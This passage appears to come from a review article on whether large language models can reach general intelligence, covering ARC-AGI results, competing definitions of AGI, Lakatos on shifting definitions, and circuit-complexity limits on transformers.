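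The result can also depend on whether "the system" includes the tools a model works with. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, had language models translate problems into a formal planning language, repair the translation in several rounds and hand it to a conventional planner. On a sample of Mystery Blocksworld problems, GPT-5.4 scored 33.3% alone and 100% in this arrangement. An LLM therefore solved every sampled problem if the whole arrangement counts as one, but if only the network counts, GPT-5.4 failed, and the 100% is what one would expect from the LLM-Modulo proposal. The distinction hardly matters for Gemini-3-flash, which scored about 97% with or without the planner. GPT-5.4's score alone is surprisingly low for a successor to GPT-5, and may reflect how the experimenters ran the model more than its ability.

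### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system adapts to tasks it has not seen. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only simple notions such as shape, number and symmetry, so knowing many facts doesn't help.

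In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, Chollet explained why he had expected LLMs to fail them. He thinks of an LLM as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human text. A prompt retrieves the program that fits it best, and the model applies it. With the right training data, such a system can become arbitrarily good at any given task. But a new task requires combining known pieces into a new program, and he held that LLMs cannot do this while answering. The scores fitted his account for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, while crude programs that tried many possible rules had reached up to 50%.

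In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. It scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private tasks with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples per task, which took 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained this model on three quarters of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released publicly was a different version.

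Chollet fully accepted the result's importance and wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would have to change, but he kept his view of LLMs. He classified o3 as a program search guided by a language model. On his account, o3 searches many possible chains of thought, each in effect a program written in ordinary language, and an evaluator model probably steers the search. He concluded that "architecture is everything" and that no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 to these scores.

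Chollet also said that he could only speculate about how o3 works, and ARC Prize's figures are compatible with a simpler explanation. Each sample may have been a single long chain of thought, with the larger run just producing more of them. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens for 100 tasks with six samples each, and the larger run used 5.7 billion tokens with 1,024 samples per task. Both come to about 56,000 tokens per sample, though a search of fixed size would also give these figures. But if o3 was a transformer trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, then its network structure had not changed, and "architecture" in Chollet's sentence has to mean training and use. His colleague Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize, also seems to have thought the problem lay outside the network structure. According to Sequoia Capital, Knoop observed that a transformer can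 in principle represent very long chains of deduction without error, and that the right learning algorithm was missing.

Optimists can cite o3 just as fairly. Interconnects pointed out that a single model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning fits the "bitter lesson" of computer scientist Richard Sutton, that general methods that use more computing eventually beat designs with built-in human knowledge. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the same kind of training is scaling or a departure from it.

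ARC Prize followed the first test with ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder tasks. Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on it. ARC-AGI-3 instead puts the test-taker into a small turn-based game without instructions, where it has to find out by trial what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends partly on how few actions it needs. People can solve all the games, but the leading models scored close to zero at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

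In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and it carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. OpenAI had already drawn attention to the effect of these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

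The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", far above its best score in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

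Both 62.7% and 99.9% are scores for Astra with software around it, because a game that lasts for hundreds of turns needs some software to carry information from turn to turn. Between requests, the Standard harness, used for the 62.7% score, discards most of what the model has worked out. The Provider Adapter, used for the 99.9% score, discards less, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it solves any part of a game. ARC Prize says it keeps the Standard harness because the harness treats all companies alike and a future AGI ought to cope with those conditions. That is a good reason for ranking models by their Standard scores, but the 99.9% is just as much a result of the same network.

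Chollet's account of LLMs did not lead anyone to expect either score. ARC Prize had also expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after learning to solve the games, yet in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called the result a step change but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals.

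### Marcus and the hybrids

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, counts the whole system as the architecture. He argues that pure LLMs will not reach AGI and that progress requires neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he assigns pattern recognition to the networks, considers them inefficient for reasoning out a plan, and calls the hybrid approach a starting point rather than a panacea. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he said in 2026 that the large companies had quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, while publicly maintaining that scaling alone would be enough. He had made the same case about earlier models in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic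 AI*.

ARC Prize reported that Astra's notes on the games were compact and almost algebraic. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", records an ordered series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In separate runs with a harness called PRO-LONG, where Astra could execute code, it wrote its own map readers, search algorithms and planners for each game. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread, gleem quoted Marcus as finding it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world.

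Critics reply that he has changed his claim, because they remember him saying that LLMs were the wrong approach and he now counts an LLM with a code interpreter as a success for his side. This is partly unfair, since he wrote in 2018 that deep learning should stay as one tool among several. Sutton raised a more fundamental objection when he told Nature that adding a "symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The article also appeared in Scientific American, where it quotes LeCun as calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. But Sutton objects to elements that people craft by hand, and the network, not anyone at OpenAI, wrote Astra's maze solver. An optimist can say that scaling produced a system that makes its own symbolic tools when a task requires them, as the bitter lesson would predict.

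Whether Astra supports Marcus's view depends on what "symbolic" means. If it means a separate program that carries out exact rules, then code tools qualify, but ARC Prize's two headline scores and Gemini's planning results come from runs without them. If it means writing down symbols and working with them, then Astra's notes qualify, but so does the algebra or Python that any LLM writes. Marcus's claim about the limits of pure LLMs would then apply to hardly any LLMs.

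His practical point, that hybrids do better, is easy to test by running the same network with and without symbolic tools. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, the highest score on the first ARC-AGI test before o3 was 53%, from a hybrid of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an evolutionary algorithm and a code interpreter. That was well above o1's 32%. The conventional planner that La Malfa and colleagues added greatly improved GPT-5.4's poor performance on Mystery Blocksworld but didn't help Gemini-3-flash. These results suggest that symbolic tools help a network most where it is weak, but they don't show that a network will always need them.

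### How wide to draw the line

The table applies the four boundaries to three results. For o1, the limit claim is that LLMs cannot plan; for o3 and Astra, it is that LLMs cannot adapt to tasks unlike those in their training. Several verdicts are conditional because OpenAI has kept much about these models secret.

| What "LLM" means | o1 on PlanBench | o3 on the first ARC-AGI test | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
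|---|---|---|---|
| Network structure: any transformer that writes token by token | Counts against the claim, if o1 is one | Counts against it, if o3 is one | Counts against it, if Astra is one |
| Training objective: only next-token prediction and human ratings | Leaves it untouched | Leaves it untouched | Leaves it untouched, if OpenAI trained Astra as it did o1 |
| Whole system: one model, with nothing else that solves or selects | Counts against it, if no hidden search took place | Probably leaves it untouched, since something had to choose among the samples | Counts against it at 62.7%, and at 99.9% if better memory is not help |
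| Product lineage: ChatGPT and its successors | Counts against it, unless OpenAI's new numbering starts a new line | Same as for o1 | Counts against it |

The claim avoids refutation in every column only under the definition by training objective. A transformer trained on nothing but text and human ratings may well be unable to plan or adapt, and the near-zero scores of nine models on Mystery Blocksworld are decent evidence for this. But the leading laboratories now use other kinds of training as well, so an investor or a government can learn almost nothing from a limit on the models of early 2024 about whether the successors of Astra could reach general intelligence.

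The claim that would matter to them is the one about product lineage, that nothing descended from ChatGPT will ever be generally intelligent. Any new release could refute it. It is also very hard to argue for, because a sceptic would have to know the limits of designs that don't exist yet. The claim covers whatever OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may invent and sell under their existing product names, including the hybrids that Marcus recommends and the world models that LeCun is building.

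A broader definition of the architecture includes more systems that could refute the claim, so a broad claim is easier to refute and worth more if it survives. Which systems a sceptic can justifiably exclude depends on the argument behind the claim. Chollet argued that LLMs only retrieve stored programs. That argument covers only systems that do nothing but retrieve, so he was consistent in excluding o3 once he believed that it searched. Russell's objection to feedforward circuits is about the structure of the network, so it still applies to a transformer after any amount of reinforcement learning, and he could not dismiss a success because the training was new. A sceptic who names the feature that causes the limit has therefore already defined which systems count. Outsiders have to be able to check for that feature before they see a system's score, and they could not do so for o1 and o3.

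## Defining general intelligence and changing the definition

Even if both sides agreed on which systems count as LLMs, they could still disagree about whether one of them had reached general intelligence. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, academics at the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that language models already have it. Several critics, talking about the same models, replied that the four had redefined the term.

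### Four kinds of definition

Some definitions go by the range of tasks a system can do. Chen and colleagues started from "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", a sentence quoted in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published a mathematical definition of this kind in 2007:

intelligence of agent π = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

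Here V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. No program can compute K for every environment, so the exact score can't be computed. The formula also has no term for human performance, so it doesn't define a score at which a machine becomes "human-level".

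Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more practical scale in 2023, with six levels from "No AI" to "Superhuman". They placed ChatGPT and Gemini at "Emerging", meaning that they match or slightly outperform an unskilled person on a wide range of nonphysical tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* pointed out that the researchers didn't specify which tasks to use, how many a system must handle to count as general rather than narrow, or how to measure the human skill for comparison.

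Economic definitions judge general intelligence by the value of the work an AI can do. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered a cruder criterion, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

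In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows, plus new experience, into skill at unfamiliar tasks. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a game, the one that needed less practice counts as more intelligent. Chen and colleagues reject this definition, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to get there plays as well as one who took a year. Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous, replied that the gap between a child and an LLM is far too large for that comparison and suggests a different way of learning. Chen and colleagues are right about what a finished system can do today, but efficiency matters more for tasks that don't exist yet, which a system can only learn when they appear.

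Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure this using ten broad abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a theory of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results by grouping tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score and consists of narrower tasks that anyone can give a model and mark by hand. A model that scores 100% counts as AGI.

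| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

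Both models scored zero for storing new memories, which includes recalling a person's name the day after the user introduced them. Engineers work around this by putting very long texts into the prompt or letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they give a false impression of generality. Someone who tests the whole system, including its notes and search tools, would give it more credit.

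The total depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable, and that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. If that comparison were taken literally and each model were scored by its lowest ability, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, and the 30-point gain would disappear.

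Many people would also fall short of 100%. The sample questions include one on the role of Iran's Guardian Council and one on the value of k for which the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equals 1. A blind person would lose most of the marks for vision, but few people would conclude that blind people lack general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that full marks would represent a "highly proficient" person, not just someone with a degree.

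Whether a model counts as generally intelligent can therefore depend entirely on the definition. Chen and colleagues count the leading models of early 2026 as generally intelligent, while GPT-5, released months before, scored 57% on the profile. Chollet's definition alone can give two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra. The model uses few actions in the ARC-AGI-3 games, so it is an efficient learner if we count only its experience in the game, but probably not if we also count its training. LeCun puts the training data of a typical LLM at 20 trillion tokens, more than a person could read in 300,000 years at eight hours a day.

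### How the bar goes up and down

In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote that if a machine played chess well, people would have to either admit that machines can think or narrow their concept of thinking. Many narrowed the concept. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, found that throughout the field's history, whenever a program did something that had seemed to need intelligence, critics decided that the task hadn't needed it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks remarked in 2002 that once researchers understand how a system does something, people dismiss it as mere computation. This habit is now known as the AI effect. It is popularly summarized as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet," a line often credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler.

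McCorduck thought the definition of "thinking" at issue was social, not scientific, and that it mattered most to intellectuals who took their identity from their intelligence. That may explain why some critics changed their minds, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to. A critic in The American Scholar gave a reason unrelated to pride. Ada Lovelace wrote in the nineteenth century that a computer can do whatever we know how to order it to perform, and the critic infers from this that computers will keep performing feats that look like thought, but that none of these feats will be thinking. This position is consistent, but no feat could ever count against it. It also fits neural networks poorly, because the engineers who train them often don't know how to order them to do what they end up doing.

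Definitions of general intelligence have also become less demanding. In 1970, Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. The later "coffee test" required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Robots turned out to be bad at such physical tasks. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI then dropped the physical world. They came to cover only cognitive tasks, and later only what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

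Executives at AI companies now use definitions of the last kind. In spring 2026, R&D World quoted Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, as saying that he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years, meaning an AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. This definition leaves out much of the economically valuable work that OpenAI's charter includes. In 2024, Sam Altman said that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that people would probably disagree about even the year it arrived. A prediction of AGI on those terms would be very hard to refute.

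Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, went further and told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which is popular for a while and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. His standard is strange because almost no human has met it, yet a machine could meet it with one lucky app and no other abilities. Huang also has a financial interest in good news about AGI, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models.

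### Two announcements that AGI had arrived

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, formerly Google's director of research, published an essay called "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They argued that the leading models performed competently even on tasks they had not been trained for, and that people would later recognise these models as the first true examples of AGI, much as they now recognise ENIAC, built in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They said the models could do almost any information task that people can do, as long as the task could be posed and answered in ordinary language and performance on it could be measured.

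In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument "an epic act of goal-post shifting". A year earlier, Marcus had consulted Legg and Ben Goertzel, two of the people who coined the term AGI, and set out criteria for it that required reliability comparable to a person's. Marcus and Davis argued that the models failed even within the limits that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had set. The models couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or write a biography without making things up, and they planned badly.

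Some of those failures didn't last, so a reader who took them as permanent limits would have been misled. Two years later, *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-authored with many others, gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for planning, though planning is worth only 1% of the total score. Marcus kept his verdict, which was consistent because he had asked for general reliability and offered the failures only as examples of its absence.

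The 2026 *Nature* article made a more careful case. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarised it, general intelligence requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real depth in each. It does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike design or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these. Chen and colleagues grouped the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the second includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the top is revolutionary scientific discovery. They held that the leading models had passed the first two, but hardly any human reaches the top tier either. Chen and colleagues also argued that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way.

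Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues change their definition of general intelligence partway through. They start from the tasks humans can do, but when critics object that LLMs have no bodies, they call the objection "anthropocentric". A definition based on human tasks is already anthropocentric. They cite Stephen Hawking as a great mind that hardly needed a body, but his case shows only that a person can be intelligent without moving much, not that a machine can do almost everything people do. They also concede that LLMs don't set their own goals, and compare them to the oracle at Delphi, which could be intelligent while answering only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter, found this treatment of agency far too brief, because on one plausible view a generally intelligent system has to form new goals when its situation changes.

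Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that "AGI" originally meant robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that no one has shown that an AI system has this. They distrust benchmarks because companies can train for them. They also distrust behaviour as evidence, and cite an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, the people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers. This is a weakness in the models, but confidence is part of behaviour, so the experiment is a better argument for testing behaviour more thoroughly than for distrusting it.

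Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that others have redefined AGI in economic terms, yet some of their evidence is economic. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years, and a report that few firms had seen meaningful returns. Slow adoption could have many causes besides a lack of intelligence, and some of the studies they cite date from 2023.

Other critics think that behaviour could never settle the matter. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that an LLM's known mechanism, statistical prediction of tokens, is enough to explain what it does. In his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone". He says that AGI is possible in principle, but everything a machine does comes from its mechanism, so a machine whose builders understood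 it could never meet his condition. He has in effect turned Brooks's remark about the AI effect into a rule. If neuroscientists one day explain the brain completely, humans would fail the same condition, unless they are exempt because the concept began with them.

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that engineers build LLMs to produce the signs we treat as evidence of thought, and that it is circular to build a system to a test and then count its passing as proof. This is a strong objection to evidence from conversation, but a much weaker one where someone can check the result independently. Salvaggio himself grants that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

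*Turing cycles* (2026) answers both yes and no to the *Nature* headline's question of whether AI already has human-level intelligence, because that intelligence is a mix of related abilities and machines have some of them. This seems the most accurate description of the models of early 2026, and it fits the uneven scores in the table above. But testing a claim that an architecture will never reach general intelligence requires a definition that a system either meets or doesn't.

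### If people are not general either

LeCun avoids the word "general" because he considers human intelligence specialised too, and simple arithmetic supports him. There are 2^(2^n) possible rules that take n yes-or-no inputs and return a yes-or-no answer. With ten inputs, that is 2^1024, or about 10^308, and nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of them. We don't notice the rest because we never have any use for them. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, agrees that general intelligence doesn't exist, "artificial or natural". She told Scientific American that some abilities work against each other. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners.

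If LeCun and Gopnik are right, the claim that no LLM can reach general intelligence is true but trivial, because no person has reached it and the world models that LeCun's company is building never will. The claim would then give no reason to prefer one architecture to another. Chen and colleagues set this view aside and assumed that humans are generally intelligent. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, thought their argument depended on this assumption.

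The limit claim becomes meaningful again if LeCun restates it in terms of human-level intelligence, the target he prefers. Human-level intelligence is the particular set of abilities that evolution and upbringing happened to give us, which includes clearing a table as well as proving theorems. A machine could surpass every mathematician and still fall short because it can't clear a table. This makes the claim easier to defend and also easier to test, since people can list the abilities, although LeCun would have to publish his list before the results came in.

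### When a new definition is legitimate

Imre Lakatos studied this problem in mathematics before he applied it to science. His *Proofs and Refutations*, first published as articles in the 1960s, is set in an imaginary classroom where pupils discuss a formula of Leonhard Euler's. For any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is supposed to be 2, as it is for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2). Then a pupil brings up a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil protests that such a monster isn't a real polyhedron, and changes the definition to exclude it. When someone joins two pyramids along an edge and gets 3, he changes it again. Lakatos called this monster-barring. It can protect the formula from every counterexample, but the pupil learns only which shapes he has to exclude.

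Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof and find the step that fails for the counterexample. One proof of Euler's formula removes a face from the solid and stretches the rest out flat. This step fails for the hollow cube because its inner and outer surfaces aren't connected. Mathematicians can therefore restrict the formula to solids they can flatten this way, and the proof gives them a reason for the restriction besides avoiding a counterexample.

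Lakatos called a scientific research programme progressive if its revisions lead to successful new predictions, and degenerating if they only protect it from contrary evidence. Newton's programme was progressive when Edmond Halley used it to correctly predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758.

This suggests two questions about a new definition of intelligence. Did its supporters give their reason for it before the result they now discount, and does it predict anything that the old definition didn't? A reason given after the result can still be good, as it was for Euler's formula, but then more depends on the predictions. If the claim is about human-level intelligence, a third question is whether ordinary people would meet the new definition.

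Chess is a mixed case. Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who had shared Hofstadter's view and then objected that Deep Blue won by brute force, checking some 200 million positions a second, was changing the standard after the result. But the objection led to a prediction that fast search alone should do badly at Go, which has far more possible moves. Strong Go programs didn't appear for almost another two decades, and they relied on neural networks. Ordinary people also do better under the new standard, which was breadth, than under the old one, since few of them can beat a grandmaster. The revision was legitimate, and it helped to create the term AGI, which researchers adopted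 partly because they thought projects like Deep Blue had narrowed the field.

In Turing's test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In March 2025, researchers at UC San Diego reported that judges had taken GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. By then critics had been rejecting the test for decades. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* objects that Turing never specified how many judges there should be, how qualified they should be, or how long they should talk. He mentioned five minutes of questioning, but as part of a forecast and not as a pass mark. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass without any intelligence, by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation. No such machine could exist, because 30 characters can form about 10^738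 texts of 500 characters, and the visible universe has only around 10^80 atoms.

Critics of the Turing test can therefore say that they gave their reason in advance, but whether their position predicts anything depends on the version. One version is the prediction that a machine can fool judges and still be incompetent at other tasks. This was true of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that convinced a third of its judges in 2014 by posing as a 13-year-old boy. It holds up less well for GPT-4.5, which can do a great deal besides chat. The philosopher Tim Maudlin defended a stronger version on Daily Nous, using the look-up table to argue that no output could ever be enough. He wrote that what a thing is made of and how it came about are also evidence, so it isn't bias to infer intelligence from a person's answers but not from a computer's. That is sound reasoning about evidence, and he may be right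 about the nature of intelligence. But his position doesn't rule out any achievement, so an investor or a government can't use a limit claim based on it to predict what machines will be unable to do.

The successive ARC-AGI tests do best on these questions, although replacing a test whenever machines start to pass it can look like the AI effect. Chollet published his definition in 2019, years before any language model did well on the first version. In his 2024 report on OpenAI's o3, he wrote that the test was no "acid test" for AGI, and that we would know AGI had arrived once nobody could think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. His forecast for o3 on the second version held, since the model OpenAI released scored far below 30%. People still pass the third version, but GPT-6 Astra contradicted ARC Prize's forecast that AI systems would need more actions than people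 do. Changing the test was still legitimate, because it exposed Chollet's view to results that could count against it, as GPT-6 Astra's did in September. A fourth version would need a new prediction as well as harder puzzles.

### Named capabilities in place of a single target

Some researchers would rather give up general intelligence as the single goal. Bender (2026) points out that even "artificial intelligence" still lacks a precise definition and covers technologies as unrelated as protein prediction, chess programs and machine translation. In a Royal Society lecture reported by R&D World, Marcus suggested that AGI might not be the right goal for now. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which is specialised for predicting the structure of molecules. Loose definitions also cause problems for lawmakers. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit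 every definition of AGI is "simply impossible".

Hendrycks and colleagues keep their definition of AGI but list several other strategically important kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it. These include AI that can design and carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, AI that can engineer and produce a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, and AI that can do all of AI research and development without people. A claim that no LLM will ever do one of these things is much easier to test than a claim about general intelligence, and a government can act on it without first defining intelligence.

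LeCun and his opponents disagree about whether one kind of system can handle whatever tasks come up, and researchers can't measure that breadth by testing only named capabilities. Developers can train for any list they have seen, and a system that passes every item may still fail at a task that is not on the list. Sceptics who are wrong about nine capabilities can also argue that the tenth is still out of reach.

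Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, try to keep the concept of breadth while dropping that of intelligence. They reject the ideas that a fixed set of tasks represents intelligence and that a hidden trait explains success. They first define a model's generality as its average performance over tasks drawn from some environment. Because an average doesn't show whether a model fails on easy tasks or hard ones, they add a second measure, the reciprocal of the spread of its successes along a scale of difficulty. This measure can mislead by giving a weaker model a higher score. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 10. Their formula gives the weaker model a generality of about 3.5 and the stronger one about 0.11. The second measure is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of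 how hard the tasks are.

The average is more useful for testing a limit claim, as long as both sides agree on the pool of tasks. They could then add success on tasks drawn at random from that pool to the list of named capabilities. LeCun could insist that the pool include physical tasks, and Brockman could ask for a separate score on tasks that need only a computer. They would still disagree about what to call a system that passed, but each would have said beforehand which tasks he expected it to fail.

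## Limit claims that rest on mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof about all transformers also covers sizes nobody has built, so it could show what a model a thousand times larger would be unable to do. The failures of today's models cannot show this. Researchers have proved limits on neural networks since the perceptron, an early design from the 1950s, and some sceptics now offer proofs that human-level AI is impossible with machine learning or with computers of any kind.

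If a proof is valid, no experiment can refute the theorem. For example, Euclid proved that the angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees. If an explorer walks from the North Pole to the equator, turns left, walks a quarter of the way round the Earth, turns left again and walks back to the Pole, her path is a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. Her walk shows only that the Earth's surface isn't flat, so Euclid's theorem doesn't apply to it.

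An argument from a theorem to a limit on AI therefore needs two premises besides the theorem:

- Theorem: no system with property P can do X.
- Premise about the architecture: every system of this architecture has property P.
- Premise about intelligence: every generally intelligent system can do X.

Suppose a theorem rules out X for any system with property P. Mathematicians can check the theorem by reading the proof. The premises that a language model has P and that human-level intelligence requires X are claims about the world, so evidence can count against them. If the model did X, it would lack P. If people cannot do X either, human-level intelligence doesn't require it.

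*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptics' arguments by the kind of limit claimed. Some sceptics argue that no program could compute what intelligence requires. Others argue that computing it would take too long, that no system could learn it from data, or that the network cannot represent it.

### What a transformer can work out in one pass

The best-established theorems are about what a transformer can represent. They compare it with a circuit, a network of logic gates without loops. Each gate takes in bits and outputs one bit. A majority gate, for example, outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates, and so the number of steps that must happen one after another. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a depth that doesn't depend on the input's length and a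 number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC0. They assumed that the model has a fixed number of layers and that, for an input of n tokens, each number inside it has on the order of log n bits of precision. About 20 bits are enough to identify any position in a text of a million tokens, but far too few to store the text.

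The proof replaces the transformer with a circuit, piece by piece. A small circuit of fixed depth can do each operation in a layer, including attention, which needs majority gates because it averages over many tokens. If each layer's circuit has a depth of 20, for example, then 100 layers have a depth of 2,000, however long the text is. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extended the result to precision far beyond practical use, so more exact arithmetic would not remove the limit.

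Tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups is a problem that may lie outside TC0. The task is to read a list of swaps, such as "swap cups 2 and 5", and work out where the ball ends up. Following the swaps one at a time works, but it is quicker to merge neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then merge neighbouring rearrangements, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and no known method avoids this. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that puzzles of this kind, with five objects, are among the hardest in a class called NC1. Computer scientists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0. If they are right, no transformer can solve the puzzle in one pass for lists of every length.

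TC0 may turn out to contain problems that are thought to lie outside it, though that would be a great surprise. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has even proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested looking for evidence by training a transformer on a problem thought to lie outside TC0. If it generalised perfectly to harder cases, this would hint that the problem is in TC0 after all, but it would not refute the theorem about transformers.

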